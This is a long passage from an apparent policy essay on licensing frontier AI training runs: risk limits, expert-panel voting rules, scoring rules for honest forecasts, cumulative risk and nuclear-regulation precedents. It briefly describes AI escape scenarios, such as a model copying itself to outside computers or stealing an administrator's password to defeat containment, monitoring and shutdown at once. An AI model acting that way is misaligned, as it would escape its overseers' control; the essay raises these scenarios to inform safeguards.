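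Later work has not overturned this advice. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The average was 1.22 for the statement that risk thresholds should inform deployment decisions, but 0.00 on whether exceeding one should trigger a strict rule, such as a ban on deployment. Schuett and colleagues attribute this neutral result mainly to the unreliability of current risk estimates. Support was also weaker for checking thresholds before training (0.46) than before deployment (1.46). Schuett is an author of both works, so the survey is not wholly independent.

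The same experts gave little guidance on where to set a limit. They mildly favoured expert opinion (0.63), limits from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59) as ways to justify a limit. But they agreed more strongly that other industries' limits might not apply to AI (0.82).

Industry's position is similar to that of Koessler and colleagues. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from an association of leading developers, describes risk thresholds as the most direct kind but currently hard to implement, and prefers capability thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework a score of 0% on whether it states its risk tolerance in numbers. OpenAI's framework describes severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but attaches no probability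 to it. In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues still found no consensus on the best methods for modelling AI risk, although the EU's Code of Practice requires developers to use "state of the art" ones.

The numbers in circulation are mostly personal judgments, such as Aaronson's 2%, and none of those here is a worked-out limit for a licence. Abaluck gives a 10% annual risk of extinction only as an example of an obviously intolerable risk, and adds that even a modest existential risk could justify a shutdown. Häggström gives no figure but puts the acceptable level far below the current risk, which he judges to be in double-digit percentages.

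### Compton's three in a million

An older limit often comes up in this debate, although it may never have existed. In 1942 or 1943 (accounts differ), the physicist Robert Oppenheimer travelled to Michigan to see Arthur Compton, another leader of the American atomic bomb project. Oppenheimer feared that the heat of an atomic bomb might fuse hydrogen in the sea or nitrogen in the air, starting a reaction that would burn the whole planet. According to a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, which the science writer Philip Ball recounts in Nautilus, Compton then decided that the project should proceed only if the calculated chance of destroying the world was less than three in a million.

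There are good reasons to doubt this. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, denied that there had been any such limit and said ignition was "simply impossible". Discover Magazine's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* also reports his view that the calculations had ruled out the danger. Many of Compton's quotations in Buck's article repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, so Ball wonders how much of the interview took place.

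The number has also changed in retelling. According to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence or risk it* (2025), Compton approved the test after calculating odds slightly below "one in three million". That is one-ninth of three in a million, and Compton calculated it rather than setting it beforehand as a limit.

The physicist Max Tegmark and three of his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. Tegmark's own estimate was 90%, according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. He hopes that a figure agreed by several companies would create political pressure for safety measures. The proposal revives Compton's calculation but not his limit on the acceptable probability,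 though an estimate of 90% would exceed almost any limit. It is still sensible to ask companies to publish their estimates and reasoning, because outsiders could then challenge both.

The comparison with AI has a serious weakness. The physicists had a calculation showing that a fireball would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it, however hot it became, but nobody has a similar argument that a very capable model will stay under control.

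### Five voting rules on one panel

With a limit in place, the regulator can compare it with a pooled probability or count how many members are below it. The invented panel's answers of 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 30% lead to different decisions:

| Condition for approval | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Mean no higher than 2% | 7.22% | Refuse |
| Median no higher than 2% | 1% | Approve |
| Simple majority below 2% | Three of five | Approve |
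| Four-fifths below 2% | Three of five | Refuse |
| No member above 10% | One member at 30% | Refuse |

Every rule except the mean depends on a single answer once the members' answers are ranked. With an odd number of members, the median and the simple majority are in effect the same rule, because both depend on the middle answer. The four-fifths rule depends on the second-highest answer, and the veto depends on the highest.

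Counting votes ignores how far each answer is from the limit. If three members say 2.1% and two say zero, the regulator refuses the run because a majority is above the limit, even though the mean answer is only 1.26%. On the invented panel, the majority rule treats the fifth member's 30% as if it were 2.1%. The mean reflects the size of the possible loss, so it fits the cost derivation better.

A veto that refuses a training run when any member answers above 10% needs a second rule, since on its own it would approve a run that all five members of a panel put at 9%. If the second rule is a 2% limit on the mean, the veto adds nothing on a panel of five, because a single answer above 10% already pushes the mean over the limit. On a panel of ten, a single answer has to exceed 20% to do that, so the veto would sometimes change the decision. The veto also lets a member who wants a refusal get one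 just by answering 11%.

### Vetoes and the unilateralist's curse

When several people can each take a risky step alone, whether anyone takes it depends on the most optimistic person. Bostrom and two colleagues named this the unilateralist's curse. If five laboratories each have an independent 10% chance of mistaking a disastrous run for a safe one, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. A licence that requires joint approval is one remedy.

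Giving every member a veto makes the panel more likely to block safe runs as it grows. If each of five members independently has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a safe run, the panel blocks 41% of safe runs. With twenty members, it blocks 88%. Defenders of the veto usually argue that a wrongful approval does far more harm than a wrongful refusal, but whether that justifies a veto depends on what happens after an objection.

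In this example, five members review 1,000 applications, ten of which would end in catastrophe. Each member independently objects to half of those ten and to a tenth of the safe runs. A catastrophe costs $10 trillion, and losing a safe run costs $200 billion. In the last column, an objection instead leads to a delay costing $20 billion, after which further tests reveal whether the run is safe.

| Objections needed to block | Catastrophes | Safe runs blocked | Total cost if refusal is final | Total cost if it is a delay |
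|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three (simple majority approves) | 5 | 8 | $52 trillion | $50 trillion |
| Two (four-fifths approve) | 1.9 | 81 | $35 trillion | $20 trillion |
| One (veto) | 0.3 | 405 | $84 trillion | $11 trillion |

A final veto is the worst of the three rules here, and a delaying veto is the best. The totals depend on invented error rates, and real members would share some of their mistakes, which would narrow the differences between the rules. But the table supports a compromise: one member can demand a specified test or a fixed delay, while a permanent refusal takes two members or a mean over the limit. A member who objects should have to name the result that would change their mind.

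Some people would extend the veto to everyone the run puts at risk. Häggström finds that the medical principle of informed consent doesn't transfer well, because it requires that every person be able to refuse, and then no project affecting many people could go ahead. He argues instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue. Such elections could set the limit, but they would be far too slow to decide on individual runs.

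### Many runs and many companies

Even a strict limit for each run can allow a large total risk. If 20 runs each carry an independent 1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.99^20 = 18.2%

If each training run carries a 2% risk of catastrophe, the cumulative risk over 20 runs is 33%, and after 35 runs a catastrophe is more likely than not. Häggström makes this objection to applying the Faust parameter separately to each new model. Abaluck's threshold of 10% a year would likewise allow a cumulative risk of 65% over a decade if the annual risk stayed just below it.

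A regulator could instead set a budget for the total risk across training runs. Keeping the chance of catastrophe over 20 independent runs below 2% requires a limit of about 0.1% per run. The budget would have to cover all companies and a fixed period, or a company could divide one dangerous run into two and use the limit twice.

The total risk is smaller if the runs share one underlying uncertainty. Suppose there is a 1% chance that current training methods produce uncontrollable models, in which case the first run ends in catastrophe, and that otherwise all 20 runs are safe. The total risk is only 1%. The true figure is probably in between, but later runs will also produce more capable models, so the regulator should not assume that early successes show later runs to be safe.

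Competition makes total risk harder to control. A company may argue that refusing its run would achieve little because a rival will train a similar model anyway. Koessler and colleagues warn that if each company's baseline includes its rivals' expected systems, every company can justify recklessness by pointing to the others. Suppose the first of five similar runs brings a 5% risk and each later one adds 0.5 percentage points. Each applicant, assuming the others will go ahead, claims to add only 0.5 points. If a regulator with a 2% limit accepts all five claims, the total risk is 7%.

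A regulator with authority over all five should therefore judge them together. If the rival is abroad and out of reach, the regulator should count only the added risk and the added benefits. Many of the benefits would also arrive through the rival, so B shrinks along with the risk. The regulator also needs evidence that the rival exists and is close. Ball writes that Compton and Oppenheimer decided to press on because they feared a German bomb, but that German scientists doubted they could finish one in time to affect the war and never pursued it with real conviction.

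### Waiting and approving in stages

The formula B/(B + L) compares approving a run with never allowing it. Usually the regulator can also wait for better evidence, and waiting can be worth more than either option, even when P is below the limit.

Keep B at $200 billion and L at $10 trillion, and suppose the developer can first test a smaller model trained by the same method. The test costs $20 billion in delay, catches 80% of the runs that would end in catastrophe, and wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones. If P is 1.5%, approving at once is worth $47 billion on average. Testing first and approving only after a pass is worth about $127 billion:

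0.985 × 0.9 × 200 − 0.015 × 0.2 × 10,000 − 20 = 127.3

Repeating the calculation for other values of P gives two limits instead of one. The regulator should approve immediately if P is below about 0.5%, require the test if P is between 0.5% and 7.3%, and refuse if P is above 7.3%. The invented panel's 7.22% is just inside the middle band, and passing the test would lower it to 1.7%, which is below the 2% limit for approval.

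Other industries already use two limits. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, and a risk below the lower limit requires no further action. Operators must make any risk between the two "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safeguards until the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. For example, a company in the middle band would have to adopt a $1 billion security measure that lowered P from 1.5% to 1.4%, because it would avoid $10 billion of expected loss. Critics say the standard is vague and can stifle innovation, but a single limit gives a company no reason to reduce a risk just below it, such as 1.9%.

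The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues supported an upper limit (1.25), a lower one (0.91) and this treatment of the range between them (0.90). They opposed a single limit (−0.67). When asked directly whether there should be two tiers, however, they averaged 0.02, so they supported the overall design less firmly than its parts.

Training in stages lets the regulator gather evidence without stopping all work. The regulator could divide a total risk limit of 2% into 0.2% for training up to the first checkpoint, 0.3% for the rest of training and 1.5% for internal use. Before each stage, the panel would see the latest test results and estimate the risk of that stage. If the estimate exceeded the stage's limit, work would stop until new safeguards or evidence lowered the estimate. Under Abaluck's condition for ending a pause, the forecast would have to stay low for a fixed period, so a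 single low forecast could not restart the run.

Before training begins, the regulator should write down which results will count as passing, because by a late checkpoint the company has spent most of the money and everyone involved will find it harder to say no. A checkpoint also can't undo earlier harm. If a model could copy itself to outside computers during the first stage, a review at the end of that stage would be too late, so containment has to be strict from the start.

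### Can a panel support a limit of one in a million?

The cost derivation gave a limit of one in 400,000 for a disaster that kills everyone alive, and a far lower limit if future generations count. Some of the borrowed limits are below one in a million for much smaller disasters. Expert judgment alone can't show that a run meets a limit of one in a million.

If a panel of five averages its answers with equal weight, one answer above five in a million would force a refusal even if the other four members said zero. The most optimistic member of the invented panel said one in 10,000, which is 20 times that. A limit this low would in practice ban frontier training, which a regulator could do without a panel.

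Experts could all give lower numbers, but they would have to be almost certain of their reasoning. Suppose they have an argument that the risk is one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument has a flaw, in which case the risk is 1%. The total risk is then about one in 10,000, nearly all of it from the possible flaw. For the total to be near one in a million, the chance of a flaw would have to be well below one in 10,000.

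Even the physicists who studied atmospheric ignition did not express that much confidence in writing. Their 1946 report found ignition very unlikely but called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Häggström compares it with OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which called for more research on the risks and described the model as "probably not yet capable" of replicating autonomously, a much weaker assurance than a one-in-a-million risk estimate.

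Experts can sometimes work with very small probabilities. The volcanologists who assessed the proposed nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain had to work with a limit of about one in 100 million a year, but they could count past eruptions in the geological record. Aircraft engineers can reach figures as low as one in a billion by multiplying the failure rates of independent systems. If three such systems each fail once in 1,000 flight hours, all three will fail in the same hour once in a billion hours.

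A developer could combine containment, monitoring and an emergency shutdown to reduce the risk. But a capable model might defeat all three in the same way, for example by stealing an administrator's password. If the chance of that is one in 1,000, the chance that all three fail is at least that high, however well each performs in separate tests. A regulator that wants a limit far below 1% should therefore ask the developer for tested, separate safeguards, and ask the panel to look for ways they could all fail together.

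## Incentives when the answers decide the outcome

So far, the members of the invented panel have said what they believe. But each knows that their answer can stop or release a project worth billions of dollars, so a member who cares about the result may give a number they don't believe. The usual remedy, paying people for accuracy, works well for questions about the weather or elections but badly for licensing decisions.

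### Paying for accuracy

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a payment. It is strictly proper if forecasters can expect the highest payment only by stating what they believe. The Brier score has this property. An expert who believes an event has probability p and states q should expect a penalty of:

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

An expert who thinks an event has probability p but reports q expects a penalty of p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The expert cannot change the first term, and the second is zero only when q equals p. Suppose the regulator pays $10,000 × (1 − penalty) for a forecast of whether a model will fail a safety test, and an expert thinks the chance of failure is 30%. Reporting 30% earns $7,900 on average and reporting 1% earns $7,059, so the lie costs the expert $841 on average.

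*Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021), a review of methods for questioning experts, notes that such arguments assume the expert cares only about the average payment. An expert who dislikes risk would give an answer closer to 50% than their real belief, because at 50% the payment is $7,500 whatever happens.

Accurate answers to the target question are much harder to reward. If the regulator refuses the run, nobody learns whether it would have been safe. If the regulator approves it and nothing happens, an expert who said 1% earns one dollar less than an expert who said 0.01%, which gives them little reason to think hard about the difference. A catastrophe may leave nobody to pay the experts, and an expert who expects payment only if the world survives does best by answering 0%, whatever they believe. This last problem applies mainly to extinction, since a regulator could still pay people after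 a disaster that killed a million. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) adds that feedback on existential-risk questions is slow and that good proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find.

The bonus can even reward lying. On the invented panel, if the fifth member honestly reports 30%, the regulator refuses the run, so there is no outcome to score and the member gets no bonus. If the same member reports 1%, the regulator approves the run, and the member's expected bonus is $7,059.

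### Forecasts that choose their own test

Researchers have studied this problem in decision markets, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. Experts forecast the outcome of each option, and the decision maker takes the option with the best forecast. The market pays only for forecasts about that option and cancels the rest. In 2010 the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed that an expert with no stake in the decision can still profit from steering it towards a worse option.

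Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, give an example with a company choosing between solar and wind energy:

1. The market currently gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The company will choose whichever has the higher final forecast, and will pay each expert for improving on the previous one.
2. The last expert to answer agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3.
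3. If the expert says so, the company chooses wind. The expert hasn't improved the wind forecast, so the payment is zero.
4. If the expert also claims that wind has no chance at all, the company chooses solar. The expert then earns an average of 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast, and the lie about wind costs nothing because nobody sees how wind would have done.

The company ends up with a 1/3 chance of profit when it could have had 2/5.

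Changing the scoring formula alone can't fix this. If the decision maker is certain not to take some option, two experts who disagree only about that option expect the same payment for any given forecast. The same forecast is therefore best for both, but it can't be honest for both. Chen and colleagues prove that strictly proper incentives in a decision market require every option to have some chance of being chosen. The decision maker must also divide each score by the probability of choosing the option it took. The score for an option with a 5% chance is thus multiplied by twenty when that option is chosen, so experts earn on average what they would if someone tested every option, and they no longer gain by influencing the choice.

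For a licence, this means approving some runs that the panel considers dangerous. Suppose that, to keep the experts honest, the regulator holds a lottery that approves one in 100 of the applications it would otherwise refuse. If a run has a 30% risk of a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion, the lottery adds an expected loss of $30 billion to that application. Reducing the chance of approval to one in a million cuts the expected loss to $3 million, but a bonus of up to $10,000 then has to rise to up to $10 billion to keep the same incentive. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a decision maker's promise to risk a bad option may not be credible. Such a promise would be hard to believe from a regulator facing a 30% risk of a million deaths. A lottery is more reasonable for small choices, such as which of two adequate monitoring systems a company has to install.

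Two later proposals avoid the lottery. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests scoring experts on observable proxies, so that their scores don't depend on the decision. A regulator could have the developer train a smaller model by the same method, whether or not it approves the full run, and pay experts for accurate forecasts of the smaller model's test results. This is practical, but it only encourages honesty about the tests. An expert can forecast the results accurately and still lie about what they imply about the risk of catastrophe.

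*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) instead makes two or more forecasters compete, so that one's gain is another's loss. It proves that the decision maker then chooses the best option in every equilibrium, that is, whenever no forecaster can gain by changing only their own answer. But the decision rule in the proof follows the most optimistic forecast for any option. On the invented panel, the member who answered 0.01% would decide the outcome, which brings back the unilateralist's curse if the members simply disagree.

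### Paying for a recommendation

The regulator could also ask an adviser which option to take, and pay the adviser according to how well that option turns out. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* shows why the payment can't also reward accurate forecasts of the details. Suppose the best option has four equally likely outcomes, while another option is certain to end badly. An adviser who forecasts honestly expects a quadratic score of 0.25 for recommending the best option and 1 for recommending the bad one, because the bad option's outcome is easier to predict.

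The payment schemes that work amount to giving or selling the adviser shares in the project. If the adviser can buy shares at rising prices, the number bought also shows how much the adviser expects the project to be worth, but not the probability of any particular outcome unless only two outcomes are possible. With several experts, the schemes work only if none of them profits from the project's failure. A competitor's employee on a licensing panel would break this condition even without owning any shares.

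The shares would have to be in the run's value to society, since the developer's shareholders wouldn't bear most of the losses from a catastrophe. With the earlier figures of $200 billion for a good outcome and $10 trillion for a catastrophe, a ten-millionth share pays an adviser $20,000 if the run goes well and costs them $1 million if it ends in catastrophe. An adviser then gains from recommending approval only if the risk is below 1.96%, as the regulator would want. But few advisers could pay $1 million, so the scheme suits investments much better than decisions that risk catastrophe. An adviser who can lose at most $100,000 gains from recommending any run with a risk below 16.7%, and one who expects nobody to collect the debt gains from recommending every run.

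### Misreporting on the panel of five

These results mostly assume that experts care only about their payment. A panel member may also want the run approved or refused, and one false answer can be enough to change the decision. In each row of the table, one member misreports and the other four answer honestly.

| Honest answer | Stated answer | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone honest | | 7.22%, refuse | 1%, approve |
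| 30% | 1% | 1.42%, approve | 1%, approve |
| 0.01% | 100% | 27.2%, refuse | 5%, refuse |
| 1% | 3% | 7.62%, refuse | 3%, refuse |
| 5% | 100% | 26.2%, refuse | 1%, approve |

Under the mean, any answer up to 3.89% from the fifth member gets the run approved, so the member doesn't have to go as low as 1%. In a two-round procedure, the member could privately answer 30% first, drop to 3.8% after the discussion, and credit a colleague's argument. Nobody could distinguish this from an honest change of mind.

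The median is harder to manipulate by exaggeration. A member at 5% who wants a refusal gains nothing by saying 100%, because 5% was already above the median. A member can change the result only by being the middle member or by moving to the other side of the median, as the member at 0.01% does. Someone who thinks a run is nearly harmless might still want to block it, for example to help a competitor or because they oppose the company. Resistance to exaggeration is an advantage, but for a catastrophe it usually doesn't make up for ignoring how high the top answers are.

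Paying experts for accuracy can't easily outweigh a large stake in the decision. The laboratory employee in the earlier example would lose $200,000 from a refusal. Even if the regulator could score the target question after every decision, it would need a maximum bonus of about $2.4 million to make it unprofitable for the employee to report 1% when they believe 30%. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) proposes compensating experts for what the decision costs them, which here would mean paying the employee $200,000 after a refusal. However, Chen and colleagues point out that this method assumes the decision doesn't affect the event being forecast, and a licence is meant to affect it. It is also unclear what payment would compensate someone who believes that approval endangers their children. Keeping people with large financial stakes off the panel is cheaper and more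 reliable.

Performance weights give experts another way to gain influence. An expert can answer the seed questions honestly, earn a high weight, and then lie on the target question. If seed scores give one expert half the weight, that expert can force a refusal at the 2% limit with any answer above 4%.

Experts may also game the seed questions, especially if one winner might take all the weight. Suppose ten forecasters all believe an event has a 70% chance, and only the one with the best score gets a seat. If all ten answer honestly, each has one chance in ten of winning. If nine say 70% and the tenth says 71%, the tenth wins whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. Asking more questions does not necessarily solve the problem. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues show in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that, contrary to common belief,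 contestants do not necessarily become roughly truthful as the number of events grows if the highest total score wins. The Classical Model uses a different score, but it often gives one expert all the weight, so ambitious experts would face a similar temptation, which equal weights remove.

### Scoring experts against one another

Since nobody can check the answers in time, some researchers pay experts for predicting one another's forecasts. In reciprocal scoring, the organiser divides forecasters into separate teams and rewards each forecaster for coming close to the other team's median. If everyone expects the other team to work hard and report honestly, each forecaster's best strategy is to do the same.

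Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested this on ten questions whose answers became known within a month, including COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly assigned 1,284 online participants to three groups and offered each group five prizes of $100. One group competed on accuracy, another competed on closeness to a panel of superforecasters' forecasts (reciprocal scoring), and the third had its winners drawn at random. Median error, in standard deviations relative to the random-prize group's average (lower is better), was −0.53 with accuracy prizes, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 with random prizes. When all five percentiles that participants gave were scored, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than accuracy prizes (−0.51 against −0.61). This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring can make people try harder on ordinary questions.

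Their other study is closer to policy. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters separately estimated how many American COVID-19 deaths each of 13 policies would prevent. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Despite this agreement, their combined median forecasts of total deaths were too low. They predicted 280,000 deaths in 2020, when the official count was just under 379,000, and about 110,000 in 2021, when the count had reached almost 317,000 by late September. In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of the 19 respondents admitted that they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their exact beliefs, by about 15% on average.

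Karger and colleagues admit that the method is not "knave-proof". Friends on different teams could agree on their answers in advance. If everyone expects everyone else to say zero, zero is the best-paid answer. A forecaster with private information also has a reason to ignore it if the other team won't have it. Karger and colleagues propose large teams as a remedy. If each person independently has a 10% chance of finding the information, the chance that everyone misses it is 0.5% in a team of 50, compared with 59% in a team of five.

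On a divided panel, reciprocal scoring can penalize honest answers. If the fifth member expects the other team's median to be 1%, the answer that pays most is 1%, the same misreport that turned the refusal into an approval. Karger and colleagues expect people to trust a team of forecasters with strong records. But in the 2023 debate on AI risk, each side understood the other's arguments well and still disagreed, so a worried expert could predict the sceptics' answer without believing it. A regulator should not use reciprocal scores to pay for answers to the target question. It could still ask members separately to predict their colleagues' answers, to find out whether they know how much they disagree.

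*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) offers a more elaborate version. Experts report in sequence, and after each report the market may close at random. It pays most participants according to how well their forecasts match the final one, which draws on more information than theirs did. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) concludes that this elicits truthful reports only if participants share a common prior, meaning they would all give the same probabilities before seeing their private evidence. Experts with rival theories of how powerful AI behaves don't meet that condition.

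In Bayesian truth serum, which the economist Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, people give their own answer and predict how others will answer. They are rewarded more for answers that are more common than the group predicted. The reasoning is that people treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's, so they should expect others to underestimate how common it is. Karger and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Frank and colleagues, who found that the method made answers to online surveys more honest.

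The method needs many respondents as well as a common prior, because in a small panel one person can change both the panel's result and which answer scores higher. Suppose the regulator asks the invented panel whether the risk exceeds 2%, and the members predict on average that 25% will say yes. If everyone is honest, two of the five, or 40%, say yes, so "yes" scores higher. If the fifth member switches to "no", the share saying yes drops to 20%, and "no" scores higher. Nobody appears to have tested either reciprocal scoring or truth serum on people whose answers could halt a project worth billions.

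### Reasons, names and a hidden limit

Requiring written reasons makes lying harder. A member who believes 30% but reports 1% has to defend 1% in writing, and colleagues can compare that defence with the member's earlier work and step-by-step estimates. The regulator should publish the reasons so that outsiders can check them too. Still, a capable expert can probably write a plausible case for either number. The 2022 tournament rewarded good explanations but didn't test whether written reasons expose deliberate misreporting.

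Anonymity protects employees from angry employers, and dissenters from colleagues or funders, but it also lets someone answer 100% without embarrassment. Karger and colleagues recommend keeping team membership anonymous to prevent collusion, and choosing forecasters who value their reputation among teammates. In their experiment, people forecast more accurately when they expected to be scored, but the experiment did not compare named answers with anonymous ones. As a reasonable compromise, the regulator could know who gave each answer, hide the names from other members during the interviews, and publish them after the forecast's deadline. On a panel of five, though, colleagues may still recognise one another from their arguments.

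Hiding the limit from the panel would reduce anchoring and make it harder to lie by just enough to change the outcome. The fifth member would no longer know that 3.8% is low enough, and the third would not know that 3% is high enough. But everyone would still know whether a higher or lower estimate helps their side, and a member who wants a refusal could answer 100%. The limit also wouldn't stay secret if the regulator published its results, because an approval at 1.8% and a refusal at 2.3% would show roughly where it is, and it couldn't be secret at all if elected politicians set it and defended it in public. No known experiment has tested a hidden limit on a licensing panel.

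## Expert panels in nuclear regulation

American nuclear regulators have used formal expert elicitation since the mid-1980s for decisions that affect public safety and cost billions of dollars, whereas no panel has yet had the power to stop an AI training run. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors and waste repositories, has to allow for earthquakes, eruptions and pipe failures that are too rare for their frequency to be estimated from past cases. It learned much of its current method from two studies with conflicting results.

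### Two earthquake studies of the same sites

In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated the earthquake hazard for the NRC at 69 reactor sites east of the Rocky Mountains. For each site, it produced a hazard curve, which gives the yearly probability that the ground will shake harder than a given amount. At the NRC's suggestion, the nuclear industry's research body, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), made its own estimates for 56 of the sites. *Branch Technical Position on the Use of Expert Elicitation* (Kotra, Lee and colleagues, 1996) reports that the two studies used essentially the same data but produced significantly different results.

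The studies handled their experts differently. Livermore interviewed its experts individually, some about where earthquakes start and others about how strongly the ground would shake at a given distance. It kept discussion to a minimum to avoid influencing them, and combined their answers mechanically. EPRI put its earthquake specialists into teams, and a few analysts at one consulting company chose and weighted three models of ground motion.

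The NRC, the Department of Energy (DOE) and EPRI later set up the seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to recommend a better method. Its report, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), found that the two studies' mean curves differed significantly at most sites, while the medians differed much less. One extreme answer can produce this pattern, as the fifth member's does on the invented AI panel.

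Livermore's ground-motion panel had five members, and the fifth gave such high estimates that analysts began to show results both with and without them. DOE's *Seismic Hazard Position* (1992) reports both sets of results for the Savannah River Site, a nuclear weapons complex in South Carolina. DOE preferred to calculate a substitute for the mean from the medians and upper percentiles, which were more consistent from site to site. When Livermore questioned its experts again, its mean estimates were significantly lower.

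Kotra and colleagues attribute the original gap between the two studies mostly to how each study combined its experts' answers. Budnitz and colleagues think that inputs and procedures both contributed, but say that no completely satisfactory explanation emerged.

NRC turned to the median for its own decisions. According to NRC's *Issue 199*, future plants had to withstand shaking with a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 on the median curve, a threshold based on 29 existing plants in the region. NRC also proposed letting applicants use either study's method. Using the median made that choice matter less, but it also meant that a single expert's high estimate could hardly affect the design.

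By 2004, preliminary work by the US Geological Survey suggested that the yearly chance of shaking beyond the design level at those 29 plants was about 6 or 7 in 100,000. This was several times the older medians, mainly because of newer models of ground motion. If the newer models are better, the older medians were too low, even though two separate studies had come fairly close to agreeing on them.

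### An integrator in place of fixed weights

Budnitz and colleagues conclude that differences between seismic studies came more from procedure than from geology. They advise against a "weak" integrator, who mechanically combines the experts' numbers without consulting the experts again. For the most contentious questions, they recommend a technical facilitator/integrator, a person or small team that runs the panel and takes responsibility for the result.

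Under this method, advocates of each theory explain it to the panel and answer challenges. The panel members evaluate all the theories, including their own. Each member then gives two estimates, one of their own view, with its uncertainty, and one of what the whole community of specialists would conclude if everyone had the same data and had heard the same arguments. The integrator uses both sets of estimates to produce a single distribution for that community, explains it to the panel, and defends it to outsiders.

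The committee gives several reasons for the extra effort. In earlier studies, responsibility was spread so widely that nobody was clearly accountable for the final numbers. Some disagreements were only misunderstandings about the question. In the committee's own trial workshops, experts disagreed about which single ground-motion model they would use, but gave remarkably similar weights when asked to weight all the models.

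A formula also cannot account for why experts disagree. Budnitz and colleagues describe two experts whose probability curves differ because one accepts a piece of evidence and the other considers it irrelevant. An integrator who has heard both might decide that the evidence matters for moderate values of the quantity but not for very low ones. The combined curve can then match one expert's curve over part of the range and lie between the two elsewhere. No fixed pair of weights would produce that curve.

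In most cases, the committee still expects the integrator to end up weighting the members equally. Equal weights are appropriate if the members have seen the same evidence, are equally credible, and together represent the wider community. A member who insists on a single theory may make the panel less representative. If hardly anyone outside a five-member panel shares that member's view, giving it one-fifth of the weight exaggerates how common it is.

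Suppose the integrator of the invented AI panel judged that one specialist in 100 shares the fifth member's view. That member's weight would fall to 1%, the other four would share the remaining 99%, and P would be 1.81%, so the regulator would approve the run. If one specialist in 20 shared the view, P would be 2.95% and the regulator would refuse. The decision would change at about one in 60, and nobody can estimate how common a view is that precisely without a survey. AI specialists could be surveyed, but most respondents would not have studied the particular run or heard the panel's arguments, so they would not be "informed" in the committee's sense.

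The treatment of outliers is also lopsided. Budnitz and colleagues define an outlier as someone whose answer is far from the others and who cannot support it with good data or reasoning. They add that an unusually low answer barely affects the mean, so reducing its weight is not worthwhile. The integrator will therefore mostly reduce the weight of high answers, which lowers the estimated risk. This may be right when a high answer has no support, but a worried AI expert may have a good argument and little data, because the relevant data would exist only after a disaster.

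The integrator also has a lot of influence over who stays on the panel. Budnitz and colleagues reproduce the removal criteria from an earthquake study at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where DOE planned to bury nuclear waste. An expert could be removed for backing one theory to the exclusion of all others, for not doing the work, or for being hostile. The second and third grounds are reasonable, but the first could remove the one member who is right. The committee wants independent reviewers to follow such projects from the start, which would provide some protection. On an AI panel, these reviewers should have to approve any removal.

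The SSHAC method is meant to represent what informed specialists believe and to produce results that stay stable for perhaps five to ten years. These aims are sensible for a regulator that has to defend its decisions in court, and they are mostly about procedure. In the trial workshops, structured discussion removed some false disagreements, but the workshops could not show whether the resulting hazard estimates were more accurate.

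NRC has kept the method and has since issued two more detailed guides, NUREG-2117 and NUREG-2213. ("NUREG" is its label for technical reports.) The 1997 version has four levels of effort, and only Level 4 has a formal panel of evaluators. At Level 3, an integrator listens to specialists debate and then makes the judgment alone or with a team. PreventionWeb's *Central and Eastern United States seismic source characterization for nuclear facilities* describes a project that used Level 3 to build a new model of earthquake sources between 2008 and 2011. Two ways of pooling expert judgments had earlier clashed in this region, but the new project had no formal panel whose separate answers had to be pooled.

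### Rules for a nuclear waste licence

While the committee was working on earthquakes, NRC staff were preparing to review DOE's application for the Yucca Mountain repository. DOE could not predict how the site would behave for thousands of years without relying on some judgment. But the staff thought DOE already relied on it too heavily, and criticised how it had run two of its earlier elicitations and used the results. Other reviewers complained that DOE drew its experts almost entirely from its own scientists and contractors.

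Kotra and colleagues set out the staff's position in 1996. They advise considering a formal elicitation if at least one of these conditions applies:

- Nobody can reasonably collect the data or carry out the analysis.
- The uncertainties are large and matter to whether the site meets the rules.
- More than one theory fits the available data.
- Someone has to judge whether a supposedly cautious assumption is cautious enough.

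A frontier training run would probably meet all four. The recommended procedure has nine steps:

1. Define the objectives and how the results will be used.
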